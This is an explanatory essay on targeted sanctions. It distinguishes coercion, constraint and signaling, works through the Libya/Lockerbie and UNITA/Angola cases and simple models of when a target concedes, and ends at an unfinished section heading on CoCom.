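# Coercing, constraining and signaling as distinct aims of targeted sanctions

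## Targeted sanctions and the three aims ascribed to them

Sanctions are restrictions, short of armed force, that a state or an international organization places on a government, a group, a firm or a person for political reasons. Most are economic, such as a ban on selling weapons to a country or a freeze on someone's bank accounts, but governments also refuse visas and expel diplomats. The party that imposes a sanction is called the sender, and the party it falls on is called the target.

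Research on targeted sanctions, which are aimed at particular people, firms, goods or sectors, now distinguishes three aims: coercing the target into changing its behavior, constraining what it can do, and signaling condemnation of what it has done. A sanction can constrain or signal without changing the target's mind. Coercion is the aim usually given for sanctions in general. Broadberry and Harrison (2026), in *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688*, say that senders restrict an adversary's trade and credit for this purpose. They contrast sanctions with economic warfare, which aims to defeat the adversary and whose means include bombs and torpedoes.

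### Who imposes sanctions, and whom they bind

Any state can impose sanctions on its own. The United States does so more often than any other, according to *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease's (2026) study for the Washington think tank CNAS. Regional organizations also impose sanctions. The European Union can do so only by unanimous decision of its member governments. The African Union routinely sanctions its own members after coups, and the West African bloc ECOWAS had sanctioned about half of its members by 2016, according to sanctions scholar Sue Eckert's (2016) *Statement for the Record* to a US Senate subcommittee.

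Chapter VII of the UN Charter empowers the United Nations Security Council to respond to threats to international peace, and Article 41 lists the measures it may order short of force, from cutting trade, transport and communications to breaking off diplomatic relations. Every UN member agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so a sanction under Chapter VII binds all of them. As Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert (2016) point out in *Thinking about United Nations targeted sanctions*, no other sanctions are both universal and legally binding. When only some countries take part in sanctions, the others and their companies weaken the effect.

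Rhodesia showed how wide that gap can be. In November 1965 its white-minority government declared independence from Britain, and the Security Council at first only called on states to cut their ties. *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (Galtung, 1967) gives estimates from early 1966 of how effective the sanctions on exports were for each country: 70 percent for West Germany, 45 percent for the United States, and zero for South Africa, Malawi and the Portuguese territories. Later in 1966 the Council made sanctions mandatory, but states do not always enforce mandatory sanctions. Eckert notes that the UN has no body to punish violations, and that many states lack the domestic law needed to freeze assets or control exports.

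### From comprehensive embargoes to targeted measures

The Rhodesian sanctions grew to cover nearly all trade, as did those the Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990 after the invasion of Kuwait. The consequences for Iraqi civilians were devastating, and the embargo did not weaken the people it was meant to weaken. Biersteker and van Bergeijk (2015), in *How and when do sanctions work*, cite Iraq in the 1990s as a case where an authoritarian government passed the losses on to its opponents and rewarded its supporters.

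The Security Council was slow to move away from comprehensive sanctions. It imposed them on the former Yugoslavia in 1992 and on Haiti in 1994, and has imposed none since. The last still in force, those on Iraq, ended in 2003, according to United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions*. Newer sanctions concentrate on leaders, their main supporters or a single sector of the economy, according to *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012). That report presents the first findings of the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (TSC), a group of more than forty scholars and officials that began work in 2009. Sanctions can also target non-state groups. In 1993 the Council sanctioned UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, and it has since listed al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and several Congolese militias.

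"Targeted" is a matter of degree. Eckert ranks the main types by how well they discriminate between the people responsible and everyone else:

| Measure, from most to least discriminating | Who mainly feels it |
|---|---|
| Asset freezes and travel bans | The listed person, firm or group |
| Diplomatic restrictions | One part of a government |
| Arms embargoes | Fighting forces |
| Commodity bans (diamonds, timber, charcoal) | The regions that depend on the trade |
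| Oil embargoes and sanctions on the financial sector | The whole population |

A comprehensive embargo falls outside this scale because it does not discriminate at all. The Council usually combines measures. Arms embargoes are the most common. Travel bans appear in 69 percent of the cases Eckert reports, and asset freezes in 66 percent.

In practice, sanctions tend to become less targeted. Banks carry out asset freezes, and a bank that cannot tell whether a payment might benefit a listed person often refuses all business with the country. When the Council froze Libyan state assets in 2011, Libyan students in the United States and Canada had their own accounts blocked.

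Sanctioning named individuals also created a legal problem that embargoes on countries never had. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi man on the UN's counterterrorism list, because it violated his right to be heard. The Security Council can bind states, but European courts will still examine how the EU treats the people on its lists.

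### The naive theory

In the older account of how sanctions work, which fits an embargo on a whole country, hardship spreads through the economy, the population turns on its leaders, and the leaders give in to save themselves. Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, called this the naive theory of sanctions and thought the case of Rhodesia refuted it.

Each step in the chain can fail. The economy adapts. Oil supplied only 27 percent of Rhodesia's energy, and most of the rest came from domestic coal, so an oil embargo hurt motorists more than industry. Individuals also adapt, and some get rich by smuggling. Hardship may also rally people to the government. In the shops of Salisbury, the capital, Galtung noticed posters that showed Rhodesians in uniform, looking determined and tightening their belts. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, had predicted that the regime would fall within weeks,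 but it lasted fourteen years (Wallensteen 2000, *A Century of Economic Sanctions*).

Galtung did the fieldwork only two months after the declaration of independence, and a single case cannot show whether sanctions work in general. Gerald Schneider (2026), in a review essay for the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, compares the effectiveness of sanctions from 1949 to 2023 and suggests that Galtung's pessimism partly reflected the Cold War, when sanctions had limited success. Few people still defend the naive theory, however, as an account of how sanctions work.

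Jones and Portela (2020), in *Evaluating the success of international sanctions*, trace how scholars continued to count a sanction as a success only if the target gave the sender what it had publicly demanded. In the most influential dataset, published in 1985, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott put the success rate at 34 percent. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reexamined the same cases and found a rate of about 5 percent. They disagreed about which concessions were real and whether sanctions had caused them, but both sides accepted concessions as the measure of success.

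Wallensteen makes a reasonable case for defining the success of sanctions narrowly. Senders usually announce at the outset what they want, so sanctions can be judged by whether they achieve it, regardless of how much economic damage they do. Governments whose sanctions have failed tend to point out how thoroughly they imposed them, but thoroughness does not count as success under a narrow definition.

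Judging targeted sanctions by whether the target complies presumes that there is a demand and that the target could meet it. It also carries over an assumption from embargoes that Biersteker and colleagues still find in most discussion of sanctions, that more pain will bring more gain. A freeze on a general's foreign bank account is not meant to make the public suffer, so if it works, it works through some mechanism other than public suffering.

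### From one aim to three

Scholars have attributed several aims to sanctions almost since they began studying them. Galtung accepted that a sender might want to punish the target as well as make it comply. According to Nossal (1989), Galtung had earlier drawn a related distinction between instrumental behavior, which tries to resolve a conflict, and expressive behavior, which releases the tension the conflict has built up.

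In 1979, James Barber sorted the objectives of sanctions by audience. Primary objectives concern the target's conduct. Secondary objectives concern the sender's own public, which the government wants to convince that it can act. Tertiary objectives concern the wider world, such as defending an international organization or a general pattern of behavior among states. Barber argued that a sender can achieve the second and third without achieving the first. The sanctions on South Africa between 1985 and 1991 fit this description, if the reference site Econlib is right that American, European and Commonwealth governments designed them mainly to placate voters at home, take a moral stand and warn future offenders.

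Two further works widened the list. In *Economic Statecraft* (1985), David Baldwin complained of an analytical "double standard" (quoted in the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War*, 2000), by which critics dwelt on what sanctions failed to do and played down what they achieved. Baldwin wanted to count a greater variety of effects, and later argued that a sanction should be judged against the sender's alternatives, since a poor instrument may still be the best one available. In 1986, James Lindsay distinguished five goals: compliance, subversion of the target's government, deterrence of others, and symbolism for international and for domestic audiences. Lindsay tried to measure all five, even checking whether US presidential candidates became more popular after sanctions went into force. Most researchers kept to compliance because the other goals seemed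 too hard to measure.

The version now in common use comes from Francesco Giumelli's 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Florence and his later book, *Coercing, Constraining, Signalling* (2011). *Bringing Effectiveness into the Debate* (Giumelli 2010), an article published between the two, classified 22 cases of EU sanctions by purpose. Only three were meant to coerce, while eight were meant to constrain and eleven to signal. If this classification is even roughly right, most EU sanctions were traditionally judged against an aim that was not their main one.

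Giumelli took part in the TSC's first workshop, in Geneva in October 2009, and the group adapted his typology for the UN. Giumelli had assigned each case one purpose in his table, but the TSC allowed a single set of sanctions to have several purposes and assessed each separately. The TSC also narrowed the signaling category. Giumelli counted almost any message to an audience at home or abroad as a signal, including a message of support, while the TSC used the term for a message about an international norm and the stigma of having broken it.

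In the sense that follows from this work, the three aims are:

- Coercion is the use of sanctions to make the target choose to meet a demand.
- Constraint is the use of sanctions to reduce the target's capacity to do a forbidden thing, whether or not it changes its mind.
- Signaling is the use of sanctions to state a norm and stigmatize its violation before one or more audiences.

The aims differ in how a sanction produces its effect, and the same effect can be produced in more than one way. Giumelli observes that a signal may also change the target's behavior. When it does, the change results from the signal rather than from the material loss.

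### One asset freeze, three aims

Suppose a businessman sends money to an armed group. The Security Council puts him on a sanctions list, and banks around the world freeze his accounts. If he can get his money back by cutting his ties with the group, the freeze is an attempt to coerce him, which will work only if he values the money more than the cause. The freeze also constrains him, because the frozen funds cannot pay for weapons whatever he decides. Because the listing is public, it also signals to other potential donors and to his own community that financing this group breaks an international norm.

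A sanction can have one of these effects without the others. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe financiers of terrorism who felt no shame at being listed, because they thought their cause was just. Their neighbors shunned them anyway. Signaling had worked on the neighbors, but coercion of the financiers had failed. Whether constraint worked would depend on how much money the group could raise elsewhere.

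The last years of the war in Angola show the same split on a larger scale. From January 1999 the Council tightened its sanctions on UNITA, which already included bans on arms, fuel and diamond exports. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, showed no sign of making concessions before he died in a military offensive in February 2002. Judged as coercion, the sanctions failed. But according to Eckert's summary of the case, the loss of diamond money left Savimbi's soldiers without salt or beer, and diplomatic sanctions closed down much of the movement's official presence abroad. The army was decisive, but it was fighting a poorer and more isolated enemy. Across all its cases, the TSC found UN sanctions nearly three times as effective at constraining or signaling as at coercing.

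Jones and Portela are suspicious of results like that one. They argue that every sanction sends a signal when the sender imposes it, so counting signaling as a success makes sanctions look better even if they have accomplished nothing more. This is a fair criticism of signaling, at least where nobody checks whether an audience understood the message. It is weaker against constraint, because an embargo that the target easily evades has failed to constrain, and an investigator can discover the evasion by tracing the goods.

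Distinguishing the three aims matters most when the sender makes no demand. Kilcrease's definition of economic pressure includes measures meant to constrain another country's capabilities "without an expectation of behavior change", and she describes the United States as using export controls at scale to degrade China's military capabilities. The success of these controls depends on what China can still buy or build, not on whether Beijing has conceded anything.

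## Coercion as a change in what the target chooses

A sanction meant to coerce can do enormous damage and still fail, because the people in charge may prefer the damage to meeting the demand. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about military threats, the American economist Thomas Schelling contrasted coercion with brute force, the strategy of "take what you want," a phrase quoted in Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?*. An army can seize a disputed province without the other side's agreement. But a government that wants a suspect handed over or a weapons program dismantled usually needs that agreement, unless it is ready to invade, so it has to make agreeing look better than refusing.

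### What has to be true for a sanction to coerce

For a sanction to coerce, the sender must demand something the target can do, and the sanction must impose a burden that the target can end by doing it. The target must also believe that the burden will otherwise continue and that complying will bring relief.

Some demands are hard for a target to meet however severe the sanctions. Alexander George, a political scientist who studied coercive diplomacy, sorted demands by whether the opponent must stop short of a goal, undo something it has done, or change its government. Jentleson and Whytock consider coercion much less likely to work once the sender demands a new government. A ruler who must give up power to comply has little left to protect by complying. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that targets comply more readily with a narrow goal, such as holding an election or turning over suspects,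 than with a general call to improve human rights. When the demand is general, neither side can easily tell when the target has done enough.

Giumelli argues that the target must be able to bear the cost of the sanctions and to escape it by complying. If the sender has confiscated and spent the target's money, the target gains nothing by giving in.

The simplest condition for a concession combines these premises. Let V be the value the target places on the disputed policy, including any prestige or support it would lose by backing down. Let C be the cost it expects from the sanctions if it holds out. The target concedes if

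C > V.

This version takes the target's beliefs about the sender for granted. To bring them in, let C be the cost of sanctions that stay in force. Suppose the target puts the chance of their staying in force at p if it refuses and at s if it complies. Refusing is then worth V − pC to the target, and complying is worth −sC, so it concedes if

(p − s)C > V.

A government values a policy at 40 and faces sanctions that would cost it 100. It thinks the sanctions are 90 percent likely to continue if it refuses to give up the policy and 10 percent likely if it complies. Conceding saves it an expected 80, which is more than the policy is worth, so it should concede. If it suspects that the sender will find a new pretext, it might raise its estimate of the chance that sanctions continue after it complies to 60 percent. Conceding then saves only 30, so it should hold out, even though the sanctions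 are as painful as before. A sender that would never lift its sanctions has no coercive leverage, because they are certain to continue whether or not the target complies.

This simplifies by treating a government as one person who weighs costs calmly, and it leaves out rewards. Jentleson and Whytock count the benefits a sender offers for compliance alongside the costs it threatens, which adds a term to the left side of the condition. They call the target's belief that refusal has consequences "coercive credibility," and the understanding that concessions will be rewarded "reciprocity." American policy toward Libya in the 1980s had plenty of coercive credibility but almost no reciprocity.

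### Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

The Reagan administration banned imports of Libyan crude oil in 1982 and of refined products in 1985. In April 1986 it bombed military sites, terrorist camps and the family compound of Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi. Officially it wanted Libya to stop supporting terrorism, but it also wanted Qaddafi out of power, so he had no reason to expect that changing his policy would bring relief. Few European governments joined the sanctions, and Italy's share of Libya's oil trade rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 33 percent in 1987. Libya went on sponsoring attacks. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people, and nine months later another brought down a French airliner over Niger, killing 171.

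In November 1991 the United States and Britain indicted two Libyan intelligence agents for the Lockerbie bombing and made five demands. Libya had to hand over the suspects, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and renounce terrorism. These terms were demanding, but Qaddafi could meet all of them and stay in power.

The Security Council urged Libya to respond in January 1992. When Libya did not comply, the Council banned flights to and from the country and sales of arms and aircraft parts. In November 1993 it also froze Libyan funds abroad and barred the sale of certain oil and gas equipment. Libya could still export oil, but its economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993, unemployment reached 30 percent, and Qaddafi put down a coup attempt by arresting some 2,000 people. It is hard to say how much of this the sanctions caused, because oil prices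 were falling and Qaddafi managed the economy badly.

Libya still had little reason to expect relief. Early in 1992 Qaddafi approached Washington through two former American officials, and in March he proposed trying the suspects in a neutral country. The officials found little interest. One of them, former senator Gary Hart, recalled that the State Department refused any discussions until Libya turned over the suspects.

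By 1997 Libya also had reason to doubt that the sanctions would last. The Organization of African Unity and the Arab League were pushing to lift them. Russia and Nelson Mandela, then president of South Africa, called for a compromise over the trial. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, wrote later that Washington began to consider other options "as our prospects for maintaining sanctions dimmed."

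In August 1998 Britain and the United States proposed a trial before a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, close to what Qaddafi had suggested six years earlier. Two days later they sponsored Resolution 1192, which promised to suspend the UN sanctions when the suspects arrived. Relief therefore depended mainly on one act that everyone could observe, although Libya also had to satisfy the French judicial authorities about the Niger bombing, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

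Qaddafi still worried that the trial would be used to bring down his regime. In February 1999 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, sent him a letter passing on British and American assurances that the suspects would not be used for that purpose. On April 5 the two suspects landed in the Netherlands, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

The remaining steps took four more years. The court convicted one suspect and acquitted the other in January 2001. Later that year American and British officials gave the Libyans a "script" of what they had to do and say about compensation and responsibility. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.7 billion. France agreed in principle to lift the sanctions but urged a delay, according to Global Policy Forum's *Libya*. The Council permanently lifted the sanctions on September 12. PBS News Hour's *U.N. Votes to Lift Sanctions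 Against Libya* (2003) reports that thirteen members voted in favor and that France and the United States abstained.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium gives the period from the handover to the final vote a score of 4 out of 5 for coercion. Libya met the demands, though not on the precise terms of the original resolutions. Yet the UN sanctions were not in operation during any of those 53 months. The Council could still bring them back, but Takeyh (1999) argued in *After Lockerbie*, two months after the handover, that it would not.

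If Takeyh was right, American sanctions, which were still in force, probably explain why Libya paid in 2003 better than fear of the UN does. Much of Libya's oil industry ran on American equipment, and it could not modernize without American companies. Officials who wanted foreign investment had been arguing with hard-liners since the mid-1990s, and Qaddafi took the officials' side in 1998. Jentleson and Whytock call such officials "transmission belts" because they carry outside pressure to the top of a regime, and call people with an interest in defiance "circuit breakers" because they block that pressure.

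The Bush administration attributed much of Libya's change in behavior to the invasion of Iraq, especially its decision in December 2003 to abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The prospect of war may also have hurried the settlement to compensate the Lockerbie victims' families. But Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects four years before the invasion. There is therefore a good case that the UN sanctions led to the handover, and a weaker case that they led to the compensation.

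### What the target stands to lose

A sender can only threaten to cut off trade that exists. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that almost half of sanctions succeed when trade between sender and target in the year before exceeded 10 percent of the target's GDP, compared with a third of sanctions overall.

The direction of this result is plausible, but trade may not explain all of the gap. Countries that trade heavily with each other are often on good terms, and a friendly target has less reason to fear that one concession will lead to another demand. A government that expects sanctions may also limit its trade with the likely sender, so the most determined targets would tend to have weak trade links in the data. The measure suits sanctions on a country better than sanctions on a person. For a sanctioned businessman, the nearest equivalent is presumably the share of his wealth held in banks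 willing to enforce an asset freeze.

Even large losses will not move a target that values the disputed policy more. For some rulers, that value includes their own survival. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out that officials who fear for their lives if they comply will gamble on weak enforcement, even when the odds are poor. Parties to a civil war may hold out under extreme economic pressure because they have no acceptable alternative, even though doing so can look irrational.

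Ideological movements resist for a related reason. If a group's followers support it because of its cause, it may lose them by giving up that cause. Biersteker and van Bergeijk consider such groups almost impossible to coerce and give al-Qaeda as an example. The TSC's first results are consistent with this view, since coercion failed more often against rebels and terrorist groups than against government leaders.

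Rhodesia and Iraq showed that governments can also adapt to sanctions or pass the losses on to their opponents. Pape (1997) adds in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* that nationalism makes even weak states willing to endure considerable punishment rather than give in to foreigners.

How easily a ruler can resist sanctions depends partly on whose support the ruler needs. In *European Sanctions Reconsidered*, a doctoral thesis, Guijarro Usobiaga (2015) studied the European Union's sanctions over democracy and human rights between 1989 and 2010. Rulers who relied on a small circle of supporters and faced no domestic constraints tended to ignore the EU's threats, while more constrained rulers had reason to comply before the EU imposed sanctions. Among autocracies, Biersteker and van Bergeijk find monarchies and regimes built around one person more vulnerable than military or single-party governments,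 because the first two have relied more on money from abroad.

The type of regime does not alone determine whether coercion succeeds, however. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, whose work Jentleson and Whytock cite, examined six American attempts to coerce Saddam Hussein's Iraq in the 1990s, using military and other means. They judged three attempts failures, two mixed and one a success. The ruler was the same each time, so the results must have differed partly because of what the United States demanded and how it pursued those demands.

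### Pape's count and the threats it leaves out

The figures on trade linkage depend on someone having sorted past sanctions into successes and failures. They use a later version of the dataset by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, whose 1990 edition Pape went through case by case. It listed 40 successes among 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, and Pape rejected most of them:

| Pape's verdict on the 40 recorded successes | Cases |
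|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Indeterminate | 3 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 |

The 18 cases in the top row matter most, and how they are scored depends on what Pape set out to measure. Pape asked whether sanctions achieve political goals independently, and expressly left aside whether they make force more effective. That question is reasonable for a government choosing between an embargo and a war, but it suits UN practice less well because the Security Council never uses sanctions on their own. All 56 episodes in the TSC's first dataset involved some other measure, from mediation to air strikes. Libya would be awkward to score by Pape's standard because the United States also threatened Libya's chemical weapons plants during the 1990s.

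Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the dataset's compilers, debated Pape in *International Security*, in an exchange whose titles included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Baldwin explored whether the two sides were talking about different things. They seem to have been in the 18 cases involving force. As in Angola, sanctions can make an army's job easier without deciding the outcome.

Another reply to Pape is that both counts use the wrong cases. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, describes coercion as a sequence of moves. The sender makes a threat, and the target either gives in or stands firm. If the target stands firm, the sender must back down or impose the sanctions, which will reduce trade for both.

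Suppose each side knows exactly how much the other is willing to bear, and they can split the demand into parts. A target that would eventually give in under sanctions does better to give in at once and avoid them, and a sender does better not to threaten a target it knows will never give in. Every threat therefore works, and senders never impose sanctions.

Governments do impose sanctions, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in practice. Each side may misjudge the other's resolve, particularly since both have reason to exaggerate their own. They may be unable to trust each other's promises, or the demand may be impossible to divide, which rules out a compromise. Drezner's own earlier model relies on the fear that a concession made today will weaken the target in a future dispute. But the models Drezner reviews all predict that the targets most willing to concede will do so before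 sanctions begin, so studying only imposed sanctions leaves them out.

Hufbauer and his colleagues recorded only five cases that ended at the threat stage, out of 116 by Drezner's count, and they rated four of the five as complete successes. Five cases are too few to prove much. More are hard to find because a government that has given in to a threat does not want its public to know, and a sender may keep quiet to avoid embarrassing an ally.

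Drezner therefore turned to disputes in which the United States threatened other countries with sanctions over trade barriers, labor standards or environmental protection. These threats are easier to observe, and other scholars had already recorded their outcomes. In three sets of such cases, a substantial number of disputes ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and the targets conceded significantly more in these disputes than in those where it imposed them.

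Scholars mainly disagree about whether this carries over to security disputes. Pape excludes trade disputes because they reveal little about more ambitious political goals. Drezner answers that the sequence of moves is the same, and that most cases in the Hufbauer dataset concern modest policy changes anyway. His answer is good for modest demands but less convincing for demands that a ruler sees as a threat to the regime, where distrust of the sender's promises is likely to be greatest.

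Security cases offer some support. In an earlier study, Drezner counted 39 occasions in the 1990s on which Russia threatened or used sanctions, and judged 59 percent of them successful. The institute behind the Hufbauer data had recorded only five Russian cases for the same period, with a 40 percent success rate. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that the threat of international sanctions helped persuade Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, to step down in 2012 and South Sudan's president, Salva Kiir, to sign a peace agreement in 2015.

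But secrecy can also hide failures, because a sender that makes a private threat and then backs down has good reason not to disclose it. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, so the success rate of threats in security disputes remains uncertain, even if Drezner is right that counting only imposed sanctions understates it.

Drezner's findings are more encouraging for a government deciding whether to make a threat than for one whose threat has already failed. By then the target has usually weighed the likely cost and decided to hold out, and most UN sanctions begin at that point. The sender may be more likely to change the target's mind if it narrows its demand or makes its promise of relief more believable, as Britain and the United States did in 1998. If the target would not concede on any terms the sender could accept, the sender can still try to restrict the money and supplies the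 target needs to carry on.

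## Constraint as a limit on what the target can do

A sanction can constrain a target that never changes its mind. A fuel embargo, for example, constrains a rebel army that still wants to attack a city but, because of the embargo, lacks the fuel to get there.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium counts withholding money, materials or technical knowledge as constraint if it makes the forbidden activity slower or more expensive. Sanctions rarely prevent an activity altogether, so claims about constraint are usually about how much the sanctions hinder it. Giumelli suggests measuring how much later something happened than it would have without the sanctions.

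Peez points out in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* that constraint is less visible than coercion because nobody can observe what the target could have done without sanctions. Anyone can see that Russia is still fighting in Ukraine. Peez thinks it is arguably fighting less effectively than it would have without sanctions, but showing this requires estimating how a better-supplied Russian army would have done.

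### How denial works and how it fails

The sender first finds an input that the forbidden activity needs and that the target cannot easily make. It then has to get enough suppliers to stop selling that input to the target. If that works, the target pays more for what it still gets, waits longer for it, or gives up the plan that required it.

Some inputs are much harder to deny a target than others. Rifles are hard to deny because many countries make them, they last for decades and smugglers can hide them. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2002) found in *Sanctions Sans Commitment* that the five arms embargoes the UN had imposed without other sanctions did very little to reduce the supply of weapons or end the fighting. They considered the embargo on Iraq, which came with many other restrictions, a success at limiting the regime's military power.

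Some simple accounting shows what can go wrong. Suppose the activity uses N units of a good each month, and the target used to import M. Let ℓ be the leakage, the share of those imports that still arrives under the embargo, and let H be what the target produces or captures for itself. Its monthly shortfall is

N − ℓM − H.

A target with a stockpile S can cover a shortfall for S / (N − ℓM − H) months before it has to cut back.

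Suppose a militia burns 100 tonnes of fuel a month, all of it imported, and has 300 tonnes in storage. An embargo that stops 80 percent of its imports leaves it 80 tonnes short each month, so its stock lasts a little under four months. If it learns to refine 50 tonnes a month, the shortfall drops to 30 tonnes and the stock lasts ten months. It could also abandon its trucks and fight on foot, which might require only the 20 tonnes a month that still get through. The embargo would then have prevented the militia from fighting with trucks as it had planned, but it would not limit its fighting on foot.

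The calculation leaves out the prices smugglers charge for the risk they take, which can drain the target's money even when much gets through the embargo. It also covers only one side of a war. Giumelli warns that an aggressor has probably stocked up on weapons before attacking, so an arms embargo on all sides may preserve its advantage.

### UNITA's diamonds, arms and fuel

The sanctions on UNITA, Savimbi's rebel movement in Angola, ran into all of these problems. UNITA lost the September 1992 election, rejected the result and went back to war. A year later the Security Council banned sales of arms and fuel to it. UNITA signed a peace agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, in November 1994 but used the years of relative peace to rearm. The Council restricted its officials' travel and closed its foreign offices in 1997, then banned its diamonds and froze its funds in mid-1998.

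Enforcement was weak until January 1999, when Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Council's Angola sanctions committee, began a campaign to tighten it. The Council then appointed ten experts to find out how UNITA was evading the sanctions. Their *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000) rests partly on interviews with UNITA defectors. Defectors have reasons to please their new hosts, but the panel used only information that more than one trusted source had confirmed.

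Diamonds paid for UNITA's war. According to an industry estimate in the UN Security Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000), UNITA produced $800 million worth of diamonds in 1996, two-thirds of Angola's total. Most came from the Cuango valley, where UNITA had about 100,000 people digging. It had to share the proceeds with foreign partners.

The Council did not ban this trade until June 1998, six to nine months after large-scale mining in the valley had stopped. By then UNITA had taken away a stockpile thought to be worth $250 million. The monitors concluded that the long advance warning had given UNITA time to hide its assets and buy more weapons. They thought an earlier ban would have helped shorten or prevent the war.

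The same warning weakened the asset freeze. Savimbi ordered UNITA's money out of the banks before the freeze began and kept most of the movement's wealth in rough diamonds, which are small, durable and easy to sell. When governments traced UNITA accounts, they found little in them. But hiding money was risky. According to the UN Security Council's panel, Savimbi left $5 million in cash with Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, and later accused him of stealing some of it.

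To buy weapons abroad, UNITA needed end-user certificates, in which a government declares that a shipment is for its own use. Mobutu Sese Seko, the president of Zaire, provided them in exchange for diamonds and cash. Brokers then used the certificates to buy arms in Eastern Europe, mostly in Bulgaria, according to the panel. Savimbi had already sent an envoy to Togo in 1993 to arrange an alternative in case Zaire became unusable. When rebels overthrew Mobutu in May 1997, Eyadéma took over as the main supplier of certificates. Togo normally kept a fifth of each shipment, in weapons or in cash.

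Enforcement stopped some deals. In 1996 a broker presented forged Zambian certificates in Ukraine and Russia, and both governments blocked the sales. But UNITA also captured large quantities of equipment from the Angolan army, which export controls could not prevent. UNITA had bought only four or five of its tanks, and the rest had belonged to the government.

Fuel was a more promising target. UNITA could not produce it or count on capturing enough of it, and fuel is bulky to smuggle. General Jacinto Bandua, the defector who had run UNITA's strategic procurement, told the panel that UNITA acquired 2.3 million litres between January 1996 and December 1998. Only 500,000 litres were left when heavy fighting resumed that December, and less than 100,000 remained in January, after UNITA had burned some twenty tanker trucks' worth in two months at most.

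Savimbi then took charge of fuel purchases and had to approve every withdrawal from the stockpile himself. The deliveries for which the panel gives quantities total about 130,000 litres in the first half of 1999, a third of what UNITA had used in those opening weeks. Other deliveries of unknown size got through. Former soldiers told the panel that vehicles had run short of fuel in battle.

This is some of the best evidence that anything constrained UNITA before its defeat in late 1999, but the embargo was only partly responsible. UNITA had bought much of its fuel inside Angola, often from corrupt sellers in government territory, and the renewed fighting largely ended those purchases. Without the embargo, UNITA could have replaced that fuel by ordering from abroad. Instead, it had to fly in drums from whichever neighbor was willing to help.

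### How much the army did

In September 1999 the Angolan army began an offensive that took UNITA's two main strongholds, Andulo and Bailundo. UNITA lost airstrips, several diamond fields and most of its ability to fight a conventional war, and its remaining forces went back to guerrilla warfare.

By December 2000 far fewer supplies were reaching UNITA, and its men often carried them over the border on foot. The UN Security Council's monitors believed sanctions had made deliveries more dangerous for transporters and much more expensive for UNITA. But UNITA also needed less fuel because it had lost most of its heavy equipment. A fall in imports can therefore make an embargo look more effective than it is. The monitors had no doubt that sanctions and military operations together were hurting UNITA's ability to fight, but they found it hard to tell how much.

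The army also made the sanctions easier to enforce. Anders Mollander, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the panel of experts, recalled that the capture of the strongholds had greatly helped its investigation. In January 2000 members of the team inspected captured equipment at Andulo and questioned soldiers who had deserted after the battle. The panel could then name the presidents and brokers who had helped UNITA, and the monitors reported that the publicity was making UNITA's old allies more hesitant.

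Paes (2009), in *From failure to success*, puts more weight on the end of the Cold War, in which UNITA had been on one side. In his view, the changing position of the industrialized countries, especially the United States, helps explain both the army's victory and why the sanctions took so long to cut off UNITA's supplies. If so, states' willingness to enforce the sanctions and UNITA's military defeat partly had a common cause, which makes it even harder to say how much credit each deserves.

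UNITA's reduced capacity for war did not make civilians safe. UN News' *Angola* summarizes an update in which the monitors described UNITA as much weaker militarily but still killing civilians and laying mines. Guerrilla attacks need few of the supplies that an embargo can block. According to the United Nations' *Chairman of Security Council's Angola Sanctions Committee Briefs Council* (2000), Fowler also worried that the gains would not last, because he expected cut-rate suppliers to reappear as soon as the world stopped paying attention.

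### Denial as a way to coerce

"Denial" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with withholding supplies. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of air power, Robert Pape uses "coercion by denial" for attempts to convince an opponent that it cannot achieve its goals by fighting. The opponent then concedes because it sees no point in fighting a war it will lose. Pape contrasts this with punishment, in which the attacker tries to make civilians suffer until their government gives in.

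Coercion by denial fails against an enemy that fights on until it has no army left, but an embargo that left the same enemy short of ammunition would still succeed as constraint.

The condition for a concession in the previous section shows how one kind of denial can lead to the other. A target concedes if (p − s)C, the expected cost it avoids by complying, exceeds V, the value it places on the disputed policy. That assumes it will get what it values if it holds out. If it puts its chance of success at q, it concedes when

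(p − s)C > qV.

The government in the earlier example valued its policy at 40 and held out because conceding would have saved it only 30. Suppose a weapons shortage now convinces it that its chance of success is one in two. Holding out is then worth only 20, so it should concede, even though the sanctions hurt no more than before. A lower chance of success reduces only the part of V that depends on winning, so a ruler who expects to be killed after surrendering has nothing to gain by accepting that the war is lost.

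The UN monitors hoped for this effect in Angola. They wrote that strict enforcement would assist in "forcing UNITA, at some time, to fully comply with the peace process." Savimbi never complied, but some six weeks after the army killed him in February 2002, UNITA's surviving commanders signed a ceasefire. They had run out of supplies and had no realistic hope of winning, so their decision looks like coercion by denial. But a much stronger army was also pursuing them, and they had just lost Savimbi, who had led them for more than three decades, so the sanctions probably don't deserve most of the credit.

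### CoCom's peacetime embargo

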